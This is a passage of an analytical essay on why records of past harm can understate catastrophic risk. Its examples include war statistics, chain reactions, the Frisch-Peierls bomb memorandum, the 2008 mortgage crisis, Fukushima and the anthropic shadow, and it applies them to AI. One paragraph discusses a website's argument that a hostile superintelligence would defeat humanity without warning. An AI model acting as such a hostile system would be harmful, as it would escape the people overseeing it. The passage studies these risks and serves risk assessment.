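In 1986, the historian John Lewis Gaddis used the phrase "long peace" for the decades after the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly. The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* later made this part of a broader argument that many kinds of violence have declined. Critics replied that a heavy-tailed process produces long quiet periods by chance. The chance of sixty years without a war that kills more than 5 million people is about 52 percent, as calculated earlier. For wars that kill more than 10 million, which occur every 133 years on average, it is 64 percent.

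People have mistaken a long calm for a lasting decline in risk before. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in the 1850s that wars had been "becoming less frequent" for a very long time and cited nearly forty years of peace as evidence. The two world wars followed within a century.

Pinker was aware of the problem, however. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to Taleb, he notes that his book has 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends in war, and a dozen on the thick tail of war sizes. He calls a war with 100 million deaths extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". His argument also draws on declines in other kinds of violence, which a lucky gap between world wars would not explain.

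Clauset tested whether chance alone could explain the relative peace since 1940, using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Only five wars that began between 1940 and 2003 killed more than about 27,000 soldiers, compared with nineteen that began between 1823 and 1939. Clauset simulated alternative histories by keeping the dates of all 95 wars and drawing their sizes at random from the whole record, so the simulations had no underlying trend toward peace. Even so, 62 percent of them contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. The present pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically significant. Under the same model, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43 percent per century.

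The test could easily miss a real improvement because there have been so few large wars, and Clauset concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. Several later studies used methods designed to find the date at which a heavy-tailed process changes. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes instead of only the largest and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change for the better. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also found a change around 1950, along with others around 1910, the 1830s and 1994.

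*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, makes the most detailed case for a decline. The paper objects to the data behind Clauset's test, which for much of the period covered include a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. The data therefore contain no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. A newer database, Project Mars, lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the rate before 1950, about 82 wars should have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000. Spagat and colleagues suggest that the rate fell after 1950 because both superpowers learned from the Korean War, which began that year, that overturning the status quo by force was ruinous, and because the war introduced the idea of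 keeping wars limited.

The evidence for a slowdown weakens as the wars get larger. For wars that killed more than about 4,200 soldiers, the same comparison gives about 40 expected wars and 28 actual ones, a difference that would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. For the largest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues find no good evidence of a slowdown, though they note that their test would probably miss one. Their data include ten wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed in the 151 years up to 1950 and four in the next 61 years, which is about the same rate.

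Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by the world's population. Doing so makes the case for a decline much stronger, even for large wars. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found that wars had not become more severe even though the population had grown strongly, which is an improvement per person but not in total. Spagat and colleagues compare the adjustment to reporting murders per person. Clauset objects that it assumes each additional person in the world adds equally to every war, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. The choice should depend on the question. Someone who wants to know their own chance of dying in battle needs the rate per person, but someone estimating how many people the next world war might kill needs the totals as well.

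So both sides can be right. Wars have probably become less frequent since 1950, but the record provides little evidence about whether a war on the scale of the world wars has become less likely. The decline may also be temporary. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as the year before.

### From large wars to extinction

Some analysts have extended the curve to a war that kills everyone. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a post on an online forum, uses the share of humanity that died in conflicts in each year from 1400 to 2000. It fits 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of those years and calculates the yearly chance of extinction under each distribution. The median is zero, the generalized Pareto distribution gives 0.035 percent, and some of the distributions with the heaviest tails give about 5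 percent.

The record can rule out the highest of these estimates. If the risk were 5 percent a year, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving those six centuries. By the rule of three, 601 years of survival set an upper limit of about 0.5 percent a year. Survival does little to distinguish between estimates below that limit.

Even a single type of curve gives very different estimates depending on which years it is fitted to. A power law fitted to the worst 48 percent of years puts the risk at roughly 0.012 percent a year, close to what the researcher Stephen Clare found with other data. Fitted to only the worst 32 years, it gives about 9 in a trillion, some 14 million times lower. The author prefers the lower figure because the worst years should be the best guide to even worse ones, and the tail falls steeply among them.

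That is a reasonable principle, but the 32 years are not 32 independent events, since a long war fills many of them. The worst years come from the Thirty Years' War only because the author multiplied the recorded deaths to allow for lost records. The expert who supplied the correction factors described them as little better than a wild guess. Without the correction, the worst years fall in the two world wars. The author also estimated the exponent by drawing a straight line on logarithmic axes, the method that Newman warns against. Most of the period came before nuclear weapons, so the process may have changed in the part of the tail that matters.

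Estimates are generally less trustworthy the further they reach beyond the data. In the terrorism study, the attack on New York was five and a half times the size of the largest event left in the record, and estimates from different curves differed by a factor of three. War killed about 1 percent of humanity in the worst year since 1400, so extinction would be about a hundred times worse than anything in the record, and changing the cutoff alone can change the estimate by a factor of millions.

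## How a technology can look harmless until it crosses a threshold

Data on small disasters can be extrapolated to large ones only if the same process causes both. When there is a threshold effect, the record from below the threshold contains too little harm to extrapolate from. How much warning an assessor gets depends on the mechanism behind the threshold. Accidents sometimes grow visibly before the worst one, but in other cases the only warning comes from measuring the mechanism itself.

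### Chain reactions

In a chain reaction, each event can trigger further events of the same kind, as when one person with measles infects others. Let $k$ be the average number of events that each event triggers directly. One starting event triggers $k$ others on average, those trigger $k^2$ between them, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the average size of the whole chain is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

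If each event triggers an average of $k$ others, a chain that starts with one event will include an average of 2 events when $k$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once $k$ exceeds 1, a chain can keep growing until it runs out of people to infect or fuel to burn. Many chains still die out by chance. If the number of events that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, about 18 percent of chains grow without limit when $k$ is 1.1. The rest stop, usually after only a few events.

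Suppose that $k$ starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a year. The average chain grows from 2 events to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10. A year later $k$ reaches 1 and the average is infinite. An analyst who has recorded the sizes of many chains can anticipate this, because an average of 10 means that $k$ is about 0.9.

The warning is easy to miss in a short record because most chains stay small even close to the threshold. In the Poisson model with $k$ at 0.99, more than half of all chains contain only one or two events, and the average is 100 mainly because rare chains contain thousands. Someone who averages twenty chains will usually get a figure well below 100 and underestimate $k$.

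If $k$ jumps, there will also be no series of growing accidents to serve as a warning. A design change can take $k$ from 0.5 to well above 1 in a single step, as with uranium, and the record until then will contain only short chains.

### The atomic bomb

Nobody had set off an atomic explosion before 1945, so none had killed anyone. But two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham had already estimated what one would do. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that a uranium bomb could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They expected the blast to destroy life over an area that would probably cover the centre of a big city, and the radioactive cloud to kill people several miles downwind.

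When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may each split another nucleus, so $k$ is the number of neutrons released per split multiplied by the share that cause another split. Two independent measurements had put the number released at about 2.3, so the reaction grows if that share exceeds 43 percent. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes, and at a critical size gains and losses balance. Frisch and Peierls calculated a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres for a sphere of the rare isotope uranium-235, or about 600 grams, and described any smaller amount as "absolutely safe".

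They also estimated how much energy a sphere of mass $M$ and radius $r$ would release before it blew itself apart:

$$E = 0.2\,M\,\frac{r^2}{\tau^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r}{r_0}} - 1\right).$$

Here $r_0$ is the critical radius and $\tau$ is the time it takes the number of neutrons to grow about 2.7-fold. At the critical radius the bracket is zero, so there is no explosion. Above that radius the energy rises very fast. They expected a 5-kilogram bomb to be about 500 times as powerful as a 1-kilogram one.

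Other physicists had already argued that a uranium bomb could not work, and their reasons were sound for the designs they had considered. Ordinary uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons. Slowing the neutrons down helps, but then each generation takes about a ten-thousandth of a second, so the uranium would expand and stop the reaction after releasing no more energy than an ordinary explosive. Frisch and Peierls noticed that nobody had seriously considered nearly pure uranium-235. It would work with fast neutrons, so the reaction would grow about 25,000 times faster. Separating the isotopes would raise $k$ above 1, and no experience with ordinary uranium could have revealed that danger.

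The memorandum's main prediction proved correct at Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, destroyed the centre of the city and killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year. Frisch and Peierls were wrong about some important details. A bare sphere of uranium-235 becomes critical at about 50 kilograms, more than 80 times their estimate, largely because they overestimated how readily a fast neutron splits a nucleus. They did not mention fire, which killed many people in Hiroshima. Fallout there was much lighter than they had predicted, because the bomb went off high above the ground.

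Frisch and Peierls named the critical size as their one real uncertainty. They wrote that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build, and that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle the point. Nobody had yet isolated a single gram of it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Their forecast was good because they built it from quantities that physicists had already measured, such as the energy released when a nucleus splits.

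*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that evidence should include more than observed harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. People could predict this in 1940 because the physics of fission was already well developed, but few forecasts about new technologies have such a solid basis.

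### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Some harms require a person or machine to complete a long series of steps. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of completing them all is $p^n$. With ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 50 to 90 percent raises the chance of completing the task from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 3.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
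|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose one group a year tries to make a weapon that takes ten steps, and better tools raise the success rate of each step by five percentage points a year, starting from 50 percent. After six years, each step succeeds 80 percent of the time. There is about a 90 percent chance that all six earlier attempts failed, but the next one has a better than one in ten chance of success. The tools improved steadily throughout, and the harm record stayed clean because all ten steps must succeed, which is very unlikely when each has only a middling chance. If the improvement continues, the record will not stay clean for long.

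Measuring the steps separately gives a much earlier warning than counting completed attacks, because an analyst can test each step before any attack happens. A hundred trials of one step are enough to estimate its success rate to within about ten percentage points, so the rise from 50 to 80 percent would be obvious.

The simple formula can give a chance of success that is too low or too high. If the group can try each step up to three times, a step's chance of success rises from 50 percent to 87.5 percent, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 0.1 percent to 26 percent. But one very hard step can keep the whole task unlikely to succeed even when the other steps become easier. If nine steps succeed 99 percent of the time and the tenth only 1 percent, the whole task succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. An assessor therefore needs to know which step is hardest and whether the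 technology makes it easier.

This matters for AI because a general-purpose system could help with many steps at once. Bommasani and colleagues collected developers' own reports from the first half of 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and one of those models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Such evaluations measure capability at individual steps, so their results can change long before any casualties appear. They do not establish that a novice could complete every step, including the physical work. Bommasani and colleagues describe the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks as growing but still unclear, and report that experts reading it disagree about whether serious harm is months or decades away.

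### Mortgage securities before 2008

An unchanged product can also become dangerous when its surroundings change. Mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from the repayments on many home loans, had an excellent record until 2007. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) reproduces figures from the rating agency Standard & Poor's for 1978 to 2004. Of the 6,137 securities the agency had given its top rating, about four (0.07 percent) had defaulted.

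Six thousand independent trials would be strong evidence, but all these securities depended on house prices. A borrower who loses a job while prices are rising can sell the house and repay the loan. If a house bought for $200,000 with a loan of $190,000 rises in price by 10 percent, the owner can sell it, pay the agent's usual 6 percent and clear the debt with almost $17,000 left. If the price does not change, the sale brings in $188,000 after the fee, which leaves the owner $2,000 short. If the price falls by 10 percent, the shortfall is nearly $21,000 and default becomes likely.

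Gerardi and colleagues found this pattern in records of Massachusetts homeowners. Foreclosures were rare and hardly varied among owners whose stake in the house was more than about a quarter of the original loan, but rose steeply as the stake shrank below that. Investors could pool many loans to spread the risk of job losses and divorces, but not the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices, which pushes many borrowers towards the threshold together.

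The analysts' data contained almost no falls in house prices. Hardly any subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit histories) existed before 1998, and house prices rose for years afterwards. The databases also counted each loan separately. If a struggling borrower refinanced twice and then defaulted, the databases recorded two successes and one failure, although one household had lost its home. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the official US inquiry, house prices began falling dramatically in 2006 and defaults rose sharply from 2007.

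It would be natural to conclude that nobody could have predicted the losses from the data available. Gerardi and colleagues tested this by separating the growth in foreclosures $f$ into two parts:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{df}{dp} \times \frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The change in foreclosures over time depends on how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices and how those prices change. A model fitted to Massachusetts data from 2000 to 2004, when prices had only risen, was then applied to what happened next. It accounted for about 85 percent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63 percent among those who bought in 2005.

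A model fitted to the years from 1990, which included an earlier fall in prices, did worse. It accounted for little more than half of the foreclosures among the 2004 buyers and a third among the 2005 buyers, mainly because it underestimated how risky recent subprime buyers were. So it was possible to extrapolate past the threshold, but this required fitting a curve rather than a straight line to the good years.

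Some banks made a similar calculation at the time. In August 2005, one investment bank estimated that a typical pool of subprime loans would lose 17 percent in a "meltdown" of house prices. Market prices later implied losses of 18.3 percent. But the bank gave the meltdown only a 5 percent chance, so that scenario added less than one percentage point to the expected loss. The analysts understood what would happen if house prices crossed the threshold, but they badly misjudged how likely that was.

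People still disagree about how much the data from the calm years were to blame. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that economic stability since the 1980s misled people who relied on historical statistics, while banks were becoming so dependent on one another that one failure could spread to others. This chain reaction is part of why a fall in house prices became a global crisis. Löffler (2009) argues that traditional risk models were not at fault, and that risk managers either failed to use them or were overruled. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also concluded that people had ignored or discounted warning signs, including an unsustainable rise in house prices. The bank's report fits Löffler's view better than the idea that the danger was invisible, although a long calm does make a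 low probability such as 5 percent much easier to defend.

### A toy model of AI thresholds

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect thresholds with the heavy-tailed distributions of the previous section. In this model, which Perrier calls a toy, some property $\alpha$ of an AI system varies at random. It might be the computing power used in training or the strength of an attack on the system's safeguards. Below a critical value $\alpha_c$ the loss $Y$ is zero, and above it the system jumps to a new and harmful state. The central theorem is that, for large losses $y$,

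$$P(Y > y) = P(\alpha \ge \alpha_c + \eta(y)),$$

where the offset $\eta(y)$ is how far past the threshold the system must go to cause a loss of $y$. Perrier assumes that this offset shrinks to zero as $y$ grows. If so, the chance of an enormous loss is practically the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all, and anyone who limits the second has limited the first.

The model's formula contradicts this assumption. For the kind of jump that Perrier uses as the main example, the offset is proportional to $y^{1/(mp)}$, where $m$ and $p$ are positive numbers, so it grows with the loss. In the simplest case, where $mp$ is 1, a loss a hundred times larger requires going a hundred times as far past the threshold. Most crossings could then be fairly mild, and the chance of a catastrophe would depend on how far $\alpha$ can go. If the offset were zero, every crossing would do unlimited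 harm.

Perrier also leaves open what $\alpha$ stands for in practice. The model shows which quantities one would need to measure, but it contains no measurements, so it is not evidence that AI has a threshold of this kind.

### The argument from base rates

The best reason to doubt any particular prediction of catastrophe is that so many technologies have never caused one. Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, or about one every 50 years. All were epidemics, wars or famines. None of the many technologies invented over the same period has caused a catastrophe on this scale by itself. Someone who expects a new technology to be different should therefore be able to say what sets it apart.

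If we count 100 major technologies since 1500 and no catastrophe, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk from the next one at about 3 percent. That is reassuring about a technology drawn at random, but a 3 percent risk of killing 80 million people would be very high.

The argument weakens when a technology resembles the things that have caused catastrophes. Epidemics spread because pathogens copy themselves, and wars become so destructive because people coordinate on a huge scale. Engineered pathogens can also copy themselves. AI systems may have both features, since they can be copied and can work together in large numbers. If only five past technologies belong in such a class and none caused a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk is still 45 percent, so their records provide almost no information about it.

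The classification also leaves out some of the harm technology has done. The Second World War, which killed about 3 percent of humanity, counts as a war rather than a technological catastrophe, although it could not have killed so many without modern weapons. Nuclear weapons count as a technology that has caused no catastrophe, because the two bombs dropped in 1945 killed about one person in 10,000 worldwide and nobody has used one in war since. A base rate that includes technologies still below a threshold will understate their danger.

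Past experience can be evidence against a risk of ruin, meaning irreversible and total loss, if the past trials tested for that risk. Taleb and colleagues argue that experience so far is never a valid argument against a risk of ruin. But they treat the risk from natural variation as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of such variations over three billion years.

### Gradual diffusion

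Another objection is that AI may be transformative, but its effects will not arrive suddenly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. New methods have to become products, people have to choose to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. A later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), adds that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. A jump in what AI can do would therefore not produce an equal jump in harm, and society would have many chances to respond.

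Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures date from 2024, and use has grown a lot since. *How to Think About Technology*, a talk published in November 2026 in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still described people's adoption of the technology as "boring even". Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised by September 2025. But the emotional effects of chatbots on some users surprised most observers, which suggests that forecasters can also fail to predict harms that do occur.

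The argument is strongest for harms that depend on widespread use, such as job losses or errors in hospitals, which should show up in the record while they are still small. It is weaker for harms that a few people could cause. One government destroyed two cities with a handful of atomic bombs, and the technology never had to spread through the economy first. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing society to withstand such dangers. They also say that their essay describes "what we view as the median outcome" and that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. A forecast of the median, even a correct one, does not show how bad the worst few percent of outcomes could be.

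In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. That seems plausible for the economy, but wide availability also means more people could attempt a harmful task with many steps.

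### Evidence that a threshold exists

A clean record cannot rule out a threshold ahead, but that is not a reason to believe in one, though people sometimes treat it that way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a technology becomes catastrophic beyond a level of power it has not yet reached. A harmless decade below that level is equally likely whether or not the threshold exists, so the estimate should stay at 10 percent. If the absence of harm could raise the estimate, people could justify any fear by pointing out that the disaster had not happened yet.

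The estimate should change when someone finds evidence about the mechanism. Frisch and Peierls named the quantity that mattered, gave a critical value and proposed an experiment that could prove them wrong. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was also specific enough for physicists to check, and it turned out to be wrong. Claims about AI thresholds vary widely in how specific and testable they are.

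*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes one of the most extreme threshold arguments. It argues that humanity would essentially have lost as soon as a hostile superintelligence existed, so any earlier disaster would almost certainly come from a much less capable system. People might then draw the wrong lesson from that disaster, for example that they needed smarter AI for defence. If this is right, we will never get a useful warning about superintelligence from past harm data. But this is an argument about what would happen after AI crossed the threshold, and we would need separate evidence that AI can cross it and would be hostile if it did.

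Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress rely on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Like a chain reaction, this progress sustains itself if each improvement makes possible, on average, more than one further improvement of the same size. It dies out if later improvements become too hard to find. The average number of further improvements is hard to measure, but researchers can test whether AI can do the research. Kapoor and colleagues write that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is growing. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

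That is evidence that the systems they tested have not crossed the threshold, but it is weaker evidence about the next generation. Research also includes much work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and AI might speed up progress considerably even if it can't write a good paper alone. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which should show whether the agents are getting closer to the threshold well before anyone is harmed.

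## What harm records leave out

Harm records can miss a danger that appears only past a threshold, but they also miss dangers that have existed all along. The last disaster may have happened before anyone kept records, or a disaster of that kind would have left nobody alive to record it. Safeguards may have prevented the harm, or it may have occurred but gone unreported. Each gap needs a different correction, and some are much easier to correct than others.

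### Records that are too short

When engineers designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, they assumed that no tsunami there would exceed 3.1 metres. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, that was the height of a wave that reached a nearby port in 1960 after an earthquake in Chile. Nobody had records of tsunami flooding at the site or evidence of earthquakes in the sea directly in front of it, and the designers took this lack of data as support for the low figure.

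The *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, estimates that the tsunami that struck the plant on 11 March 2011 was about 13 metres high. The ground around the four worst-hit reactors was 10 metres above sea level, and the water there was up to 5.5 metres deep. The flooding disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted.

A few decades of measurements were unlikely to include such a wave. Suppose a coast gets one about once every thousand years, at random. Forty years of measurements would then have a 4 percent chance of including at least one, four centuries of written records a 33 percent chance, and three thousand years of geological traces a 95 percent chance.

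A large tsunami leaves a lasting geological trace because it carries sand inland, where it remains as a layer in the soil. Geologists map how far the layer extends, date the material above and below it, and calculate what kind of earthquake would have flooded that area. Researchers had done this for the tsunami of 869 well before the Fukushima accident in 2011, and historians had known about the tsunami for much longer. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, note that a 1974 catalogue refers to 19 studies of it published between 1868 and 1969.

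TEPCO raised its estimate of the maximum tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. But it used a standard Japanese method that relied on historical data and assumed that no earthquake off Fukushima would cause a tsunami, so the new estimates left out that risk, as the old one had.

In 2008 the company tried two other assumptions. One calculation assumed that an earthquake like the one that struck further north in 1896 happened off Fukushima, because a government research body thought one could happen anywhere along the same ocean trench. It gave a wave of 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the shore, which would run up to about 15 metres on land and flood the main buildings. The other used a provisional model of the 869 earthquake and gave a wave of 8.7 to 9.2 metres.

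TEPCO treated both results as hypothetical. It asked Japan's civil engineering society to review the assumptions and searched the coast for tsunami sediment. It found traces of the 869 tsunami in the north of the prefecture but not in the south. The search ended in March 2010, according to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011). The society was still reviewing the assumptions when the tsunami struck in March 2011. The IAEA found that TEPCO had taken no interim measures in response to the higher estimates and that the regulator had not made it act promptly.

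The sediment predicted the disaster only in part. The wave in the 869 model was slightly lower than the ground under the reactors, although water can rise higher as it runs inland. Sediment can show that a large tsunami happened and how far it reached, but estimating its height elsewhere on the coast requires a model, which may be wrong.

The more accurate warning came from assuming that a known earthquake could happen elsewhere along the trench. Using evidence from similar places is another way to lengthen a record, since a century of data from ten similar coasts can be worth up to ten centuries from one. The plant's designers could have done the same in the 1960s. They based its design height on the Chilean earthquake of 1960, one of the largest ever recorded, but did not consider what a similar earthquake would do off Japan.

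The Onagawa plant, further north and closer to the epicentre, faced a wave of about the same height and survived. Its owner, a different power company, had interviewed local people in 1968 and concluded from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that the highest wave was likely to be about 3 metres. But its engineers also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose heights at the site they did not know, and built the plant at 14.8 metres. The 2011 earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, leaving only about a metre to spare. The company was somewhat lucky, but it had allowed a larger margin because of the missing heights, whereas TEPCO had taken missing data as a reason for a smaller one.

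### Disasters that leave no observers

The geological record cannot show us a disaster that would have prevented humans from existing. If an asteroid had sterilised the Earth two million years ago, nobody would be here to find the crater. However common such disasters are, people can only live on a planet that has escaped them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this leads us to underestimate the risk of events that could wipe us out. The paper uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could have survived to observe.

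If 1,000 planets like the Earth each had a 50 percent chance of a giant volcanic eruption in the last million years, on average 500 would have had none. If inhabitants survive an eruption only 10 percent of the time, another 50 planets would have had one and still be inhabited. People could then study the past on 550 planets, but they would find an eruption on only 50 of them, or 9 percent. Anyone who took 9 percent as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

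In general, if $P$ is the chance of the event and $Q$ is the chance of surviving it, the share of inhabited planets with such an event in their past is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If nobody survives, $Q$ is zero and no inhabited planet has the event in its record, whatever the true risk. If the inhabitants survive 90 percent of the time, 47 percent of inhabited planets have the event in their record, close to the true 50 percent. The effect is therefore large only for events that would probably kill everyone, and is negligible for reactor accidents and terrorist attacks.

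*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts that survivors on dangerous planets see too few disasters, but argues that this should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. People are more likely to be alive if their planet is safe, so being alive is evidence of safety. The two effects cancel, and a long record is as good a guide to the risk of catastrophe as to the risk of any other event.

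To see how they cancel, we can add 1,000 safer planets where the chance of an eruption is only 5 percent per million years. Suppose an inhabitant of one of the 2,000 planets finds no eruption in the last million years. This is true of 500 dangerous planets and 950 safe ones, so the chance that the planet is dangerous falls from 50 to 34 percent. A distant astronomer would reach the same figure. But if the inhabitants ignore their own survival and compare only the records of surviving planets, the chance stays close to 50 percent, because 91 percent of surviving dangerous planets also had no eruption. The difference grows with time. After ten million years without an eruption, the chance that the planet is dangerous is about 1 in 600 if survival counts as evidence and 29 percent if it does not.

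A version of Russian roulette suggests that survival should count as evidence. A player picks one of two guns at random, knowing that one nearly always fires and the other almost never does. The player survives the first shot and must then keep the gun or switch for a second round. About half of the players who planned to keep the same gun would survive both rounds, while almost all who planned to switch would die. The player therefore has a reason to keep the gun, but would have none if surviving the first shot were no evidence about which gun it was.

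A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that the universe may contain so many planets that some will have survivors whatever the risk, so it is no surprise that survivors exist. That reply works only if we reason as though each of us were picked at random from all observers at the same stage of their planet's history. It is hard to justify choosing that group over, say, all observers who ever live. Thomas's argument seems stronger, but philosophers still disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence.

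In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a way to put an upper bound on the risk without relying on the Earth's survival. Suppose catastrophes sterilise planets at random, on average once every $\tau$ years. The chance that a region of space escapes for a time $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$. If $\tau$ is short, few regions escape for long, and nearly all observers will live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is evidence against a short $\tau$.

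They started from an estimate $f(t)$ of how many habitable planets formed at each date. The share of observers whose planet formed at time $t$ is then proportional to

$$f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

The time that observers take to evolve does not affect the result, because it reduces the chance of survival by the same factor for early and late planets. If catastrophes came every 2.5 billion years on average, 5 percent of observers would live on a planet that formed at least as late as the Earth. The share would be 1 percent if they came every 1.6 billion years, and 0.1 percent if they came every 1.1 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that sterilising catastrophes happen less often than once per billion years.

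The dispute about the anthropic shadow makes little difference in this case. If we count almost 4 billion years of life on Earth as a record with no such catastrophes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.75 catastrophes per billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit at the same level of confidence is 0.4. Under both limits, the risk in any one century is less than about 1 in 10 million.

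That limit applies only to natural events that would permanently sterilise a planet, so it is not a general reassurance about human survival. An asteroid that killed every human but left bacteria alive would not count. The dates at which planets formed also contain no information about nuclear war or engineered microbes, which became possible only in the last century. The limit does cover disasters at particle colliders, but only because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature.

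### Safeguards that keep the record clean

Sometimes a record shows no harm because something prevented it, and the record becomes a poor guide once that protection is gone. The Fukushima plant stands on the site of a natural bank that was about 30 metres high. Before the plant opened, TEPCO cut the bank down to 10 metres, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater to the reactors, and put the foundations closer to bedrock. Synolakis and Kânoğlu quote a Japanese seismologist who said that of course the site had no record of major tsunami damage, because a high cliff had stood there.

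A record of few measles cases can mislead in the same way, because it may reflect vaccination rather than a lack of danger. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 15 others. If 95 percent of people are immune, that number falls to 0.75, and by the formula for chain reactions the average outbreak has four cases. At 90 percent immunity, each case causes 1.5 more on average, and an outbreak can keep growing. Decades of tiny outbreaks at 95 percent immunity are therefore no evidence that 90 percent would be safe, or that vaccination is unnecessary.

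If a danger arises $\lambda$ times a year and the safeguard fails with probability $f$, harm occurs $\lambda f$ times a year. A harm record can reveal only this product, not how often the danger arises or how often the safeguard fails. Suppose the sea rises against a town's flood wall once a year and the wall fails 1 time in 100. The town floods about once a century. If the council neglects the wall until it fails half the time, the town will flood about every two years, although the sea is no more dangerous than before. Analysts can correct for this by counting how often the safeguard was needed and checking separately that it still works.

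Even a safeguard in perfect condition may protect only against events like past ones. After a tsunami in 1983, the Japanese island of Okushiri built a 4.5-metre wall. Ten years later, an 11-metre flood overtopped it in places.

This gap also matters for AI, because companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who misuse them. People would probably carry out more attacks with AI without these measures. A low number of attacks is therefore weak evidence about how much harm a model with the same abilities would cause if anyone could remove its safeguards.

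### Harms that nobody reports

Many harms never enter the record. For AI, most of the public record comes from journalism. The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of news reports about harm involving AI, and its editors group reports of the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also relies on the news but searches it automatically. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to classify them by type and severity.

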